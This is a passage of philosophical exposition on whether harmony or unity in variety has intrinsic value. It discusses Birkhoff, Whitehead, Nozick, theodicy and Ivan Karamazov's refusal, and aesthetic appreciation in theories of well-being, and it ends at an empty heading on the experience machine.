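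Even within Birkhoff's own scheme, the score depends on how one chooses to describe a figure. The Greek cross has twelve sides, but they lie on only eight lines, and he counted the lines. If he had counted sides, its score would be 0.50 instead of 0.75. Tipping a square onto one corner also lowers its score, because its sides are no longer horizontal and vertical. Its sides and angles don't change, so on Moore's strict definition its intrinsic value can't change either. Birkhoff was measuring how a figure appears to an upright viewer, which makes sense if the aim is to predict what viewers will like. He also meant his scores to be compared only within one class of objects, such as polygons or vases, so they can't show whether a string quartet is worth more than a square.

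### Whitehead and Hartshorne: harmony within an experience

The British philosopher Alfred North Whitehead located the harmony in the experience instead of the object. He thought the basic things in the world are momentary events, which he called actual occasions. Each occasion takes in the events that preceded it and combines them into something new. He regarded all of them as moments of experience, though most are much too simple to be conscious. According to the Whitehead Encyclopedia's *Cosmological and Civilized Harmonies* (2008), he thought each occasion had value of its own simply because it achieves some definite unity, and in this sense each is a small work of art. If he was right, Moore's world without minds is impossible, because wherever anything exists there is some experience, and the experience has the value.

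Whitehead held that value grows with the strength of a harmony, which depends on its "massiveness," or how many elements it includes, and its "intensity," or how coherently it combines them. An experience can easily become coherent by including only similar elements or blurring the differences between them. It has more value when it combines elements through what Whitehead called contrast, so that their differences contribute to the whole. In a quartet, for example, a listener hears the cello and violin lines more vividly when they contrast with each other. This idea also helps explain why discords often please people in the best music, an effect that Hutcheson noticed but called mysterious. On Whitehead's view, a discord can strengthen the whole as long as the listener still hears it as part of the piece.

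Whitehead's best example was Chartres Cathedral, where nearly four thousand statues each have their own character yet belong to one building. But some successful works are far from this model. Brancusi's sculptures of birds leave out nearly every detail for the sake of unity, while a Mahler symphony includes so much that it almost loses its unity. The Whitehead Encyclopedia places the best works near the middle, with as much massiveness and as much intensity as possible, and adds that there is no formula for finding that point. So Whitehead can explain why the richer of two equally coherent experiences is better, but he can't say how much coherence a given gain in richness is worth.

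The American philosopher Charles Hartshorne, who developed Whitehead's ideas, illustrated this middle position with a circle crossed by two axes. One runs from complete order to complete disorder, and the other from the trivially simple to the overwhelmingly complex. Beauty is at the centre. An experience that is somewhat too simple is merely pretty, and one whose complexity nearly defeats us is sublime. Experiences outside the circle are too monotonous, chaotic, trivial or overwhelming to have any aesthetic value.

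The diagram conflicts with Hutcheson's rule, under which more uniformity is always better if variety stays the same. A follower of Hutcheson might answer that variety does not stay the same, because a composer who makes every bar predictable from the last also removes most of the piece's variety. This seems right for music, where people hear variety partly as surprise, but it also means uniformity and variety are harder to separate than the rule implies.

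What counts as trivial or overwhelming depends on the listener. A tune that bores an adult may be just complicated enough for a small child. Hartshorne, who also studied birdsong, proposed that birds which sing almost without a pause tend to have more varied songs because they would otherwise reach a threshold of monotony, though ornithologists have disputed this. An adult, a child and a thrush could therefore each have an experience at the centre of the diagram. Hartshorne needs a measure outside the diagram, such as the total richness of the experience, to say that the adult's is worth more.

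A hedonist can accept most of the diagram as psychology. Creatures stop enjoying what bores them and can't enjoy what they can't follow, so pleasure will tend to peak somewhere in the middle. She disagrees with Whitehead and Hartshorne only about cases where two experiences are equally pleasant but one unifies more contrast. They would have to call that one better, while she would call the two equal.

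### Nozick's degree of organic unity

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the American philosopher Robert Nozick extended Hutcheson's rule far beyond art and experience. He proposed that the intrinsic value of nearly everything is its degree of organic unity. Wang (2007), in *A Philosophical Investigation of the Myth of Organic Unity*, quotes his account, in which this degree rises with the diversity of the material if its unity is fixed, and with its unity if its diversity is fixed. Nozick added that more diverse material is harder to unify to a given degree.

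Nozick used "organic unity" to describe a structure whose diverse parts are tied together so tightly that the whole maintains itself, like a living body and unlike a heap of stones. The term is easy to confuse with Moore's principle of organic wholes, which concerns only how the value of a whole relates to the values of its parts and doesn't require the parts to fit together.

He started from rankings that he expected his readers to share:

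1. People prefer paintings that unify diverse shapes, colours and themes to paintings that are simple and monotonous.
2. Scientists prefer theories that explain diverse facts together. Newton's theory covers falling bodies and tides as well as the planetary orbits that Kepler described.
3. People rank human beings above other animals, animals above plants, and plants above rocks, and biologists find more complicated and tightly coordinated patterns in the higher organisms.
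4. Degree of organic unity is the best explanation of all these rankings.
5. So degree of organic unity is probably what intrinsic value consists in, at least for the most part.

A person combines many specialised cells into one body, and combines beliefs, desires and intentions into a plan of life. She also remains the same person through decades of change. Wang points out that, by this standard, a whole human life contains far more organic unity than sixty seconds of it.

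Nozick wanted the theory partly to answer the old question of why anyone should be moral. A successful thief may feel that he has lost nothing by his wrongdoing, but Nozick thought that his penalty was a less valuable existence, and remarked that "not all penalties are felt". A hedonist will reply that an unfelt penalty does not reduce the thief's well-being. Nozick may be able to agree, because a life can be less valuable without being worse for the person who lives it. But then the theory gives the thief a reason to regret his life only if he cares how valuable it is.

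Nozick offered this as a conjecture. He allowed that other things, such as pleasure, might also have value. He hoped that organic unity would account for 90 per cent of the variation in intrinsic value and said that even 60 per cent would be a good start.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) objects that Nozick gave little evidence for the rankings. He cited supportive writers on art, biology and science but did not survey those fields or discuss opposing views. The article finds his case most convincing for science, but even there scientists may want unified theories because a theory that explains many unrelated facts is more likely to be true. A conspiracy theory can tie an election, a plane crash and a bus strike into one story, and nobody thinks its unity makes it valuable.

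The ranking of living things is weak evidence for a different reason. Human beings are more complex than worms, but they can also think and suffer in ways that worms can't, and the higher animals feel more than plants do. To show that organic unity explains the ranking better, Nozick needs cases where differences in organic unity don't match differences in consciousness. Plants and rocks are one such case, since presumably neither feels anything, and some people do think a tree is worth more than a boulder. But a rainforest seems to unify more diverse material than a single child, and most people would not say that the forest is worth more, which favours his opponents. Philosophical Disquisitions raises a still more awkward problem, which is that people differ in how well they unify the various sides of their lives, so some human beings would have more intrinsic value than others. It finds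 that idea repugnant, as many readers will.

The figure of 90 per cent would also be less impressive than it sounds. As an illustration, a rock might be worth 0, a plant 10, a miserable animal 35, a happy animal 65, a miserable person 85 and a happy person 115. In a sample of two rocks, two plants, one happy and one miserable animal, and one happy and one miserable person, knowing only what kind of thing each one is would account for 93 per cent of the variation in value. A measure could therefore reach Nozick's target without distinguishing a happy life from a miserable one.

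### What counts as a part

To score anything for unity and diversity, one first has to decide what its parts are and which relations among them matter. Nozick recognised this difficulty when he discussed a gramophone record. The grooves have the same structure as the music, since each feature of the sound corresponds to a feature of the groove. The musical relations among the tones strongly unify the performance, but the corresponding relations among the grooves do little to unify the record as a physical object, because different relations matter in physical objects.

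That verdict is sensible, but something has to determine which relations matter for which kind of thing. If musical relations matter because people can hear them and can't hear grooves, the score depends on human hearing. A creature that felt the grooves with a fine needle might find the record as rich as people find the music. If Nozick insisted that the tones really are more unified, whoever hears them, he would need to explain what makes a relation unifying, and he gave only examples. According to Wang, the British philosopher Simon Hailwood made a similar criticism, that Nozick never explained in enough detail how a thing's unity is related to its diversity.

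The same freedom makes the theory hard to test on art. Henry James had condemned *War and Peace* as a "large loose baggy monster", but Nozick denied that his theory, which rewards unity, would favour Flaubert over Tolstoy. He counted the size and importance of Tolstoy's themes as part of the diversity that the novel unifies. He also said that the diversity need not all be present in the work, and gave Picasso's line drawings as an example. Both judgements may be reasonable, but a critic who can choose which themes to count can raise the score of any book she admires.

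Some philosophers of art welcome this freedom. Focosi and Corvino describe Richard Shusterman's view that readers who find a work incoherent look for an interpretation that makes the incoherence part of a larger coherent meaning. They use this view to defend modern art against the charge that it abandoned harmony. The view is good advice for readers, but it means almost any work will turn out to be unified if the reader tries hard enough. Monroe Beardsley, whom they also discuss, thought nobody could list all the conditions that make a work cohere, because composers keep discovering new ones.

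Measures that equate beauty with the shortness of a pattern's description still depend on the language chosen for the description. Talk of harmony is nonetheless meaningful. Listeners who know the style usually agree that a Haydn quartet is more coherent than the same bars in random order, and any reasonable way of dividing the music into parts gives that result. Comparing a quartet with a tree, or a tree with a person, is harder, and Nozick conceded that things from different realms will often be impossible to compare.

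### Pleasure and pain

Pleasure and pain are a harder test for these measures. Almost everyone agrees that pleasure is good and agony is bad, but it is not obvious that pleasures are more unified than pains. Severe pain can unify a mind completely, in the sense that the sufferer attends to nothing else. Such a mind may lack variety, but the same is true in some intense pleasures, and many pains are varied. A widow's grief may bring together forty years of memories, love and regret, all closely connected. A man lying in a warm bath feels a simple contentment. By the standard of unity in variety, her experience is far richer than his, yet most people would much rather have his.

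Whitehead tried to meet this kind of objection by treating pain and sorrow as felt discord, in which the elements of an experience damage one another. This is plausible for a toothache, which spoils everything else one is trying to do. It fits the widow less well, since her memories and her grief deepen each other. Whitehead could say that her longing conflicts with the fact that her husband is dead. But an eager traveller also longs for something she does not yet have, and her longing may be delightful. If the widow's longing counts as discord and the traveller's as contrast, the classification seems to be based on the unpleasantness instead of explaining it.

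A defender could look for the difference in the brain rather than in how the experience feels, for instance by proposing that pleasant states involve more symmetrical brain activity. That is an empirical hypothesis, so reflecting on how grief feels can't confirm it.

Nozick had an easier answer because he allowed pleasure a value of its own, separate from organic unity. He could say that the widow's grief has more value of one kind and the contented man's bath more of another. This position is reasonable, but organic unity then no longer explains why pain is bad, which is an important omission for a theory of value.

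### Well-organised cruelty

A machine's parts can work together perfectly to do something terrible. Nozick considered concentration camps, which combined guards, railways, files and timetables into highly organised systems. If unity in variety is good, the camps seem to have had considerable intrinsic value.

Nozick replied by distinguishing organic unity from merely organised unity. A camp's efficiency does not make it valuable, because its purpose is to destroy organic unities, namely the lives and communities of its prisoners. He also held that disvalue is more than a lack of value. A heap of gravel has very little unity, but a camp actively destroys unity, so its value is negative. Wang reports that Nozick considered either granting that the camp has value but counting it as evil, or marking it down because it scores badly on the separate dimension of goodness. Wang thinks he preferred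 the second option, which again relies on something other than organic unity.

The reply works well enough for camps built to kill, but it is less convincing for cruelties meant to preserve a social order. In a caste society, for example, each group might have its own work, dress and rituals and depend on all the others. The rulers might want every group to survive and stay in its place, including the one whose members spend their lives cleaning sewers. Such a society would be both highly varied and tightly unified. Hailwood raised the related case of oppressive societies that ignore the diversity of their members. Nozick could say that the sewer cleaners' own lives have been made narrow, but he would then have to weigh the unity of their lives against the unity of the society, and his theory provides no way to do this. It would also seem strange to object to the caste system only because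 some part of it has too little unity in variety.

Shani, in *The Lure of Beauty*, gives defenders of harmony another reply by distinguishing harmony from coherence. The waves in a laser beam and the movements of a rowing crew are coherent, but any beauty they have is accidental. Harmony, by contrast, necessarily has aesthetic qualities such as grace, pleasantness and joy. Nothing about a concentration camp is graceful or joyful, so a camp can be coherent without being harmonious. But this reply builds qualities that people already value into harmony, so it isn't available to someone who wants to explain what makes things good by how their parts fit together.

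Wang himself proposes to subordinate organic unity to a preference account of value. R. M. Hare distinguished the simple principles that people follow in daily life from the critical thinking used to select them. For Hare, critical thinking means asking which principles would best satisfy people's preferences overall. "Pursue organic unity" might be a good principle for daily life, because it encourages people to visit museums and helps them plan their lives. If it also encouraged people to build camps, critical thinking would lead us to reject it or add an exception. Wang is right that this removes the problem of the camps, but it makes organic unity valuable only as a means, whereas Nozick had claimed that it was valuable in itself.

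*Value Theory* (2014) draws a more modest lesson from such attempts. Unifying the many things that seem good is an advantage in a theory, but not if the theory has to ignore values that seem compelling. Accepting Nozick's theory mainly because it is so unified would be a little ironic.

Someone might still hold that unity in variety is one good among several. Suppose that two camps inflict exactly the same suffering and kill the same number of people, but one is perfectly coordinated and the other is chaotic. If unity always adds some value of its own, the coordinated camp must be slightly better. Many people will feel that it is worse, perhaps because organised killers usually kill more people, although the example rules that out. Even those who set this aside may doubt that coordination makes the camp any better.

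If the coordinated camp really is worse, unity might work as a multiplier. If it multiplied value by 1.5, for example, something worth 10 would become worth 15 and something worth −10 would become worth −15. Unity would then matter a great deal, but it would have no value of its own, and an unheard quartet would be worth nothing unless the music already had some value to multiply. A defender who wants unity to have value of its own can claim instead that it adds value only to wholes whose parts are good or neutral. Moore's principle allows this, since the value of a whole as a whole can depend on what its parts are. The restricted claim still covers the mountains, the quartet and the well-planned life, and the camps are not a counterexample to it. But applying it requires first knowing, on some other ground, that suffering is bad.

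## Ivan Karamazov's refusal: harmony that needs victims

A defender of harmony who lets unity add value only to wholes without bad parts is more cautious than Augustine or Leibniz. Augustine was a bishop in Roman North Africa in the early fifth century, and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz was a German philosopher who wrote some 1,250 years later. Both believed that a perfectly good God had made a world with much suffering and sin, and both explained this partly by saying that the evils make the whole more beautiful. Philosophers call an explanation of why God allows evil a theodicy, a word Leibniz coined.

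### Shadows and dissonance

In *City of God*, Augustine compares the universe to a picture made more beautiful by well-placed shadows. He says sinners likewise add to the beauty of the universe, although they are ugly when considered by themselves. He also compares history to a poem that gets its elegance from setting opposites against each other.

He may not have thought the picture needed its shadows. In the same chapter he says that if nobody had sinned, good creatures alone would have filled the world and made it beautiful. Perhaps he meant only that God arranges sins well once people have committed them, as a painter might work a spill of ink into a drawing. If so, God makes the best of evil, but it doesn't follow that the world is better for having it.

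In *The Ultimate Origin of Things*, Leibniz (1697) asks the reader to cover all but a small part of a fine picture, which will look like a jumble of colours. He argues that people who judge the universe by a few thousand years of history are seeing only a part this small. He adds that composers mix dissonances with smooth harmonies to make the listener anxious, so that the return of order gives more pleasure, and that a diet of sweet things soon becomes insipid.

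According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil*, Leibniz thought God couldn't simply leave out the worst parts of a world, because everything in it is connected. God could have saved another person only by choosing a different world. Thomas Aquinas had made the same point with the example of a harp, where tightening one string too far destroys the melody. As a young man, Leibniz had gone further and told a correspondent that sins, taken together with their punishment, are good because they are harmonious. He admitted that this was harsh and asked the correspondent not to show it to anyone.

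These comparisons have two weaknesses. First, the examples from food and music concern what people enjoy, so a hedonist can accept them without thinking that harmony has any value of its own. Second, none of the comparisons involves one person suffering for another's benefit. A shadow is not harmed by being dark, and the person who eats the bitter food is the one who then enjoys the sweet more, but in the universe one person may get the bitterness and another the sweetness.

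Leibniz saw this problem. He denied that a perfect universe would be good enough if the human race were miserable in it. He claimed that misfortunes lead to the greater good of those who suffer them, as a seed must suffer in the ground before it bears fruit. But he also said that individuals are taken into account only as far as the universal harmony allows.

### Ivan's argument

The best-known reply to this kind of theodicy comes from Ivan in Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), in a conversation with his younger brother Alyosha, a novice monk. Ivan accepts God. He also believes that an eternal harmony will come, and that something will happen in it precious enough to justify all that human beings have done and suffered. But he refuses to accept that harmony. The covered picture doesn't answer him, because he already supposes that he will one day see the whole canvas.

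Ivan restricts himself to children because people might say that adults share in the world's guilt. One of his cases is a five-year-old girl whose parents beat her and shut her all night in a freezing outhouse, where she prayed to God to protect her. Another is an eight-year-old serf boy who threw a stone in play and hurt a general's favourite dog. The next morning the general had him stripped and made him run, then set the hounds on him while his mother watched.

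Ivan imagines that in the final harmony the mother embraces the general, and she, the boy and the general all cry out that God is just. He admits that he might join in if he were there, but says he doesn't want to. He thinks the mother may forgive the general for her own suffering, but has no right to forgive him for her son's. Punishing the general in hell wouldn't help either, he says, because the boy has already been torn apart, and a universe that contains a hell isn't harmonious. So Ivan refuses to take part in the harmony, which he describes as respectfully returning his entrance ticket.

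Ivan then asks Alyosha to imagine designing human destiny so that people will be happy in the end and have peace and rest, but the design requires torturing one small child to death. He asks whether Alyosha would agree to be the architect. Alyosha says he would not, and that he can't believe people would accept happiness on those terms.

### Outweighed or defeated

Ivan says that the torture is essential to the design, and the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm offered a way to explain what that might mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm*, he distinguished evils that good things balance off from evils that the whole defeats. When a good part balances off or outweighs a bad part, one simply adds their values. Suppose a woman has a toothache in the morning, worth −4, and hears a wonderful concert in the evening, worth 10. Her day is worth 6, but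 it would have been worth 10 without the toothache, so an all-powerful God who wanted her to have a good day would have left it out.

Defeat depends on the principle of organic wholes. It occurs when a bad part is worse than the whole that contains it, even though no separate good part makes up for it. Chisholm's example is a person who feels pain at what he takes to be his own bad behaviour. If a man believes that he once betrayed a friend, his pain at the memory is bad, but it is also the right response to what he thinks he did, and this fittingness can make the whole state less bad than the pain alone. Chisholm allowed that the whole state might even be good. The betrayal itself isn't part of that state, since the man may have misremembered and betrayed nobody.

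| Case | Bad part | Other part | Added by the combination | Whole | Without the bad part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothache, then concert | −4 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Remorse, partly redeemed | −4 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Remorse, fully redeemed | −4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are only illustrations, and the definition of defeat doesn't need them. Lemos (2010), in *Chisholm's definition of organic unity*, counts it as a merit that Chisholm never mentions a sum of values, since one only has to judge which of two things is better.

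In both cases of remorse, the whole defeats some of the pain's badness, but the pain makes the whole better only in the last row. Leibniz needed this kind of defeat, because if evils were only partly redeemed, God would still have done better to leave them out.

Even the last row supports a theodicy less than it seems to. It compares a man who is sorry with a man who has the same memory and doesn't care. If the betrayal really happened, it would have been better still if he had never betrayed his friend and had nothing to be sorry for. The same is true of many goods that seem to need evils. Forgiveness, for example, is good after an injury, but it is a poor reason to injure anyone.

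Chisholm thought defeat could be useful to a theodicy. He denied that God uses evils as means to good ends, because an all-powerful being could reach those ends without them. But even God could not remove a defeated evil and keep the same whole, since the evil is one of its parts. Chisholm suggested that some of the evil in the world might be necessary to enhance what is good and that the world might defeat the rest. He did not claim to know this, and thought a wise theodicist wouldn't either.

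### Adams's condition

Marilyn McCord Adams, an American philosopher and a Christian, accepted Chisholm's distinction but asked where the defeat takes place. For an ugly patch of colour, belonging to a beautiful painting is enough, because the patch has no life of its own to go well or badly. In *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God*, Adams argues that people need more than to be part of a good whole.

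Adams is concerned with what she calls horrendous evils. These are so bad that if someone has suffered or done one, there is reason to doubt that their life could be a great good to them on the whole. Her list includes the abuse of children that Ivan describes. She considers the possibility that the most perfect possible world order includes such horrors. She asks whether knowing this would give a mother who had eaten her own baby any less reason to wish she had never been born. She also asks whether it would console a truck driver who had accidentally run over his child to learn that God had accepted the accident in order to get the best world he could. Adams thinks that explanations of this kind make things worse, because they suggest that God is indifferent to the people involved.

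Adams requires that God defeat horrendous evils within the life of each person who takes part in them, so that each life is a great good to the one who lives it. She supports this condition with a test adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose whether to enter a world as human beings without knowing whose place they will have. She thinks rational people would stay out of any world whose all-powerful manager leaves such horrors undefeated in the lives of those who suffer them.

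The test shows that such a world is a bad bet for the people in it, but it doesn't show that the world has no value as a whole, and Adams can allow that it has some. In *Problems of Evil*, Adams (1988) had already complained that philosophers were defending God as a producer of global goods and neglecting the more pressing question of how good God is to each person.

Adams believed that God meets her condition after death, through an intimacy good enough to defeat anything. She compared the victims to a two-year-old having heart surgery, who can't understand why his mother allows it but knows from her care that she loves him. According to *On Letting Go of Theodicy*, she thought victims would eventually see the horrors as points of contact with a God who also suffered, and would stop wishing the horrors had never happened. Without an afterlife, the condition plainly isn't met for the eight-year-old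 boy killed by the general's hounds.

*Evil and the Limits of Theology* calls Adams's work the most thorough development of Ivan's kind of point. But her solution may not satisfy Ivan. He imagines an ending in which the dead boy and his mother praise God's justice together, and he still objects. He seems to think that a victim's later acceptance doesn't make it right to have hurt him. This is plausible in ordinary cases. If a gang kidnaps a woman, she may meet her future husband in captivity and come to be glad of how her life turned out, but the gang was still wrong to kidnap her.

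### What does Ivan refuse?

Ivan could be denying that the final harmony has any value, or he could be granting its value and denying that it justifies a child's torture. He says that the harmony is "not worth the tears of that one tortured child", which supports the first interpretation because it sounds like a judgment of how good the harmony is. A little later he says that "too high a price is asked for harmony", which supports the second, because something can have too high a price and still be valuable.

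If Ivan is denying that harmony has value, he thinks a world is no better for its parts fitting together, even though he supposes that everything, including the child's suffering, will finally fit. Augustine and Leibniz would then be wrong in principle, not just in their examples, because fit among a world's parts would not make it good. A defender could instead claim only that harmony improves worlds without victims. Ivan's cases don't refute this narrower claim, but it can't support a theodicy or give any value to the harmony of a world like ours.

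Ivan also says that there can be no harmony unless someone atones for the tears. On this view, a world has to be just before it can count as harmonious. The defender could then say that the fault lies with this world and not with harmony. But a harmonious world may be good only because it is just, with the fit among its parts adding nothing.

If Ivan objects only to the suffering that harmony requires, harmony keeps its value and he is setting a limit on how people or God may pursue it. Most people similarly think a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to get organs for five patients, even though five lives are worth more than one. They still think saving five lives has value.

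The question to Alyosha fits this second interpretation better. The architect's aim is to make people happy and give them peace, and the question doesn't mention beauty or harmony. Alyosha would hardly say that the happiness of the whole human race has no value. He refuses because of what he would have to do to get it. So hedonists can't treat Ivan's argument as a problem only for people who believe in harmony. A hedonist who thinks that we should always produce the most pleasure has to tell Alyosha to accept the job. So does Moore, at least in *Principia*, if the finished design would contain more good than any alternative. Anyone who thinks that the design is best but that Alyosha should refuse it has to give up the idea that producing the most good is always right.

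One difficulty for this interpretation is that Ivan is not the architect. The girl has already wept and the boy is already dead, so returning his ticket spares neither of them. If he objects only to the suffering that the harmony requires, he must also believe that one shouldn't enjoy what other people had to suffer for. That isn't a strange belief. Someone might refuse to live in a house that slaves had built, knowing that her refusal freed nobody, and still think the house beautiful.

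### The hind and the lion

Augustine extended his defence to nature. Some creatures die to make way for others, the weaker give way to the stronger, and whatever is eaten becomes part of the eater. He thought this order was beautiful, and that people fail to notice because they are caught up in one part of it and can't see the whole. Many people now admire a savannah in a similar way. The lions and the antelopes have shaped each other, and without the lions the antelopes might be slower and less graceful.

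Ivan did not blame the predators, and remarked that no tiger would think of nailing people up by their ears. But in the harmony he longed for, the hind lies down with the lion. If he meant that harmony has no value when it includes victims, and if antelopes can be victims, then the savannah's order doesn't make it a better place. If he was objecting only to creating victims for the sake of harmony, the savannah may be better for its order, but people shouldn't create more suffering to get more of it. A landowner who stocked an empty island with rabbits and foxes for the beauty of the chase would be in the architect's position. Rangers who leave an old savannah alone would not, although they might wonder, as Ivan did, whether they should enjoy its harmony.

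Adams wrote her condition for persons, and it is hard to see how an antelope could meet it. An antelope that dies in its first week has no later life in which anything could defeat its suffering, and even an older one probably can't find meaning in what happened to it.

The suffering is also probably not part of the beauty at all. If antelopes ran from lions exactly as they do now but felt no fear or pain, the chases and the balance of numbers would be the same, and so would everything else an observer could admire. The pain is therefore unlike a dark patch in a painting, which can't be removed without changing the picture. Real animals run because of fear and pain, so their suffering is a means to the order rather than part of it. The order could then outweigh the suffering, but it couldn't defeat it in Chisholm's sense. Even if conflict can be harmonious, as the American philosopher Eric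 Schwitzgebel claims, it doesn't follow that the loser has to suffer.

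## Aesthetic appreciation in theories of well-being

Ivan Karamazov wondered whether he should enjoy a harmony that required other people's suffering. When nobody has suffered for the beauty, a simpler question is how much good it does people to enjoy it.

Suppose three people spend an hour looking at what they take to be a great landscape. Ruth stands on a ridge above a real valley. She sees how the line of the river connects the woods to the peaks behind them, and the sight moves her. Sam sees and feels exactly what Ruth does, but he is in a perfect simulator, and the valley he believes in doesn't exist. Walter stands next to Ruth. He has heard that the view is great and believes it, but he notices nothing special about it and enjoys only the warm sun on his face. All three feel equally strong pleasure, and none of them ever learns anything that would spoil it. Whose life gains the most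 from the hour?

### Moore on the parts of appreciation

In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore analyses the appreciation of beauty, one of the two goods he valued most. Because he rejected the phrase "good for", he would have asked which of the three viewers' states of mind is the best thing for the world to contain, not which viewer benefits most. But his analysis is useful for either question.

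Moore thinks that in the best kind of appreciation, a person perceives an object's beautiful qualities, feels an emotion that suits them, and correctly believes that the object exists. Each part has little or no value alone, but by the principle of organic wholes the combination can have great value. He thinks we don't place much value on the state of mind of someone who sees that a picture is beautiful but feels nothing. The emotion that Beethoven's Fifth Symphony arouses would also have little value if someone felt it without hearing any music. When someone feels an emotion suited to beauty towards something ugly, Moore thinks the whole state is often very bad.

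Perception can fail even when a person's eyes and ears work perfectly. A man may look at a beautiful picture and see nothing beautiful, because the qualities he notices aren't the beautiful ones. Moore imagines someone who hears every note of the symphony but none of the melodic and harmonic relations between them, and who therefore misses even its smallest beautiful elements. Walter is like this. He can see the river, the woods and the peaks, but he doesn't see how they go together, so what he misses is the harmony of the scene. (Moore didn't think harmony or anything else could serve as a single criterion of beauty. He held that the qualities that set a beautiful object apart are as essential to its beauty as the ones it shares with others.)

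When an emotion suits its object, there is also a kind of harmony between the person and the object. But Moore calls an emotion appropriate to a kind of beauty when the two together form a better whole than that beauty would form with any other emotion. Fitting feeling is therefore better than unfitting feeling by definition. Anyone who wants to explain the value by the fit needs some other way to tell that awe suits a mountain and amusement doesn't.

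Ruth and Sam differ only in whether their belief is true. Suppose a reader pictures the same valley while reading a poem, without any view about whether it exists. Moore thinks the reader's state is very good, that a true belief in the valley would make it much better, and that a false belief would make it worse. So he would rank Ruth first, then the reader, then Sam, with Walter far behind. He would still find great value in Sam's experience, because Sam perceives beautiful qualities and responds to them. Oddly, Sam's hour would be better if someone told him the truth and he went on admiring the valley as a fiction.

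Moore supports this ranking by imagining a universe that contains only one person, who enjoys beautiful scenery and admirable company for all eternity, although none of it is real. He judges this universe greatly inferior to one in which the person's beliefs are true. The person never learns the truth, so the distress of finding out can't explain the difference. The real scenery might add some value of its own, but Moore gives inanimate beauty too little value for this to explain the whole difference. He then compares someone who merely imagines certain beautiful objects with someone who believes they exist. The objects exist in both cases, but he still finds the believer's state much better.

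This last comparison supports the value of truth less than Moore supposed. The two people differ in whether they believe in the objects, and Sam is a believer too. Perhaps conviction improves an experience whether or not the belief is true. So Moore's case for the value of truth rests mainly on his judgement about the eternal illusion.

If he is right, a real hill of modest beauty could benefit Ruth more than a simulated Himalaya benefits Sam. Moore accepted such consequences. He even thought the world would improve if we could replace the best representational paintings with equally beautiful real objects. Few gallery visitors would agree to that exchange, though this may be because they also admire how the artist painted the scene.

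### Parfit's list and Reichlin's tests

Objective list theorists turn Moore's claim about good states of mind into a claim about what benefits people. Derek Parfit gave a well-known version in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The good things on his sample list include moral goodness, rational activity, knowledge, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. The bad things include being deceived and taking aesthetic pleasure in what is ugly. Ruth does best on this list. Sam may count as aware of true beauty, since the qualities he sees are beautiful, but the deception counts against him. Walter gains nothing unless the list also includes pleasure. Parfit went on to suggest a hybrid view, which requires both a worthwhile object and enjoyment of it. This view seems harsh, since it implies that Walter's hour in the sun is worth nothing to him.

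The main argument for such lists is that they match what people say they want. In *The Desirability of the Good* (Reichlin 2025), the philosopher Guy Fletcher argues that people usually name several things they want for those they love, such as health, friendship and knowledge, without supposing that these all come down to one. Most parents would probably choose Ruth's hour over Walter's for a daughter, even after hearing that the pleasure is equal. But they would also expect a girl who can see the beauty of one valley to enjoy many others later, and a hedonist can count those later pleasures.

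Another objection to lists is that their items look arbitrary. Reichlin answers that a good belongs on the list if and only if it is desirable, and that to be desirable is to meet five conditions.

1. Most people want the good most of the time.
2. Most people who get it welcome it, even if they didn't want it before.
3. The satisfaction it gives lasts.
4. People who have it without noticing its benefit can come to appreciate it.
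5. People miss it deeply when they lose it.

He thinks friendship, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health all pass. On aesthetic experience, he points out that most people want music, novels, films or beautiful places, and that their satisfaction revives as they continue and become expert. He adds that losing one's sight or hearing is so bad partly because it takes away basic aesthetic pleasures. He treats people's desires as evidence that something is good, not as what makes it good, so this isn't meant to be a preference account.

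However, a hedonist could use much of the same evidence. If people go blind and miss the pleasures of looking at things, their loss is at least partly a loss of pleasure. Sam's experience might also pass all the tests in a society with cheap and perfect simulators, where people wanted simulated valleys, enjoyed them for years and missed them when the power failed. Reichlin could answer that Sam still lacks knowledge, which is a separate item on the list. That seems right, but then Ruth does no better than Sam on the tests for aesthetic experience, and her advantage is that she isn't wrong about where she is.

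### Contact with the good

In *The good life as the life in touch with the good*, Lovett and Riedener (2024) try to say what the items on such lists have in common. They hold that some things are impersonally good, meaning that they warrant a positive response from anybody. On their view, a person's life goes well to the extent that she is in contact with such things, and contact with bad things makes it go worse.

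Lovett and Riedener explain contact in terms of dispositions. Petrol is disposed to burn when someone lights it, and the fire manifests this disposition. If an arsonist uses the petrol and goes to prison, its flammability is part of the reason he is there, but his imprisonment doesn't manifest it. Similarly, a beautiful valley is disposed to please sensitive people who look at it. When Ruth looks and feels pleasure because of this disposition, her pleasure manifests the valley's beauty, so she is in contact with it. Walter's pleasure manifests only the sun's power to warm him. He still gains something, because they regard most pleasures as impersonally good in themselves, and his pleasure shows itself in his liking where he is.

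A person can also have contact with beauty by creating it. Leonardo's talents are manifest in the beauty of his *Last Supper*, so painting it was good for him in a way that admiring it could not have been. Moore's account of appreciation omits this benefit. If Ruth had planted the woods herself, Lovett and Riedener could say that she benefits both from appreciating the valley and from having helped create its beauty.

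Lovett and Riedener calculate how much a person gains from contact with a good thing by multiplying the thing's value by how intimate the contact is. If a valley's beauty is worth 10 and Ruth's contact with it is 0.4, she gains 4. If the beauty is worth 0, she gains nothing, so their theory needs beauty to have value of its own. Moore's theory doesn't need this, because he could treat unseen beauty as nearly worthless and, by his principle of organic wholes, still put a high value on appreciating it. Lovett and Riedener simply assume that the universe contains impersonal goods such as beauty. Someone who doubts this can agree that the valley merits awe and still ask why feeling awe should make Ruth better off.

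Sam is a difficult case for the theory. Lovett and Riedener think that living in a pleasant illusion isn't good for anyone. But if the simulator's designers made its images beautiful, Sam's pleasure presumably manifests that beauty, as it would if he were looking at a painting. He is then in contact with something good, even though he is wrong about what it is. Lovett and Riedener could count his false belief as contact with something bad, but a false belief that lasts only an hour would have to be very bad to cancel what he gains.

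### The experience machine

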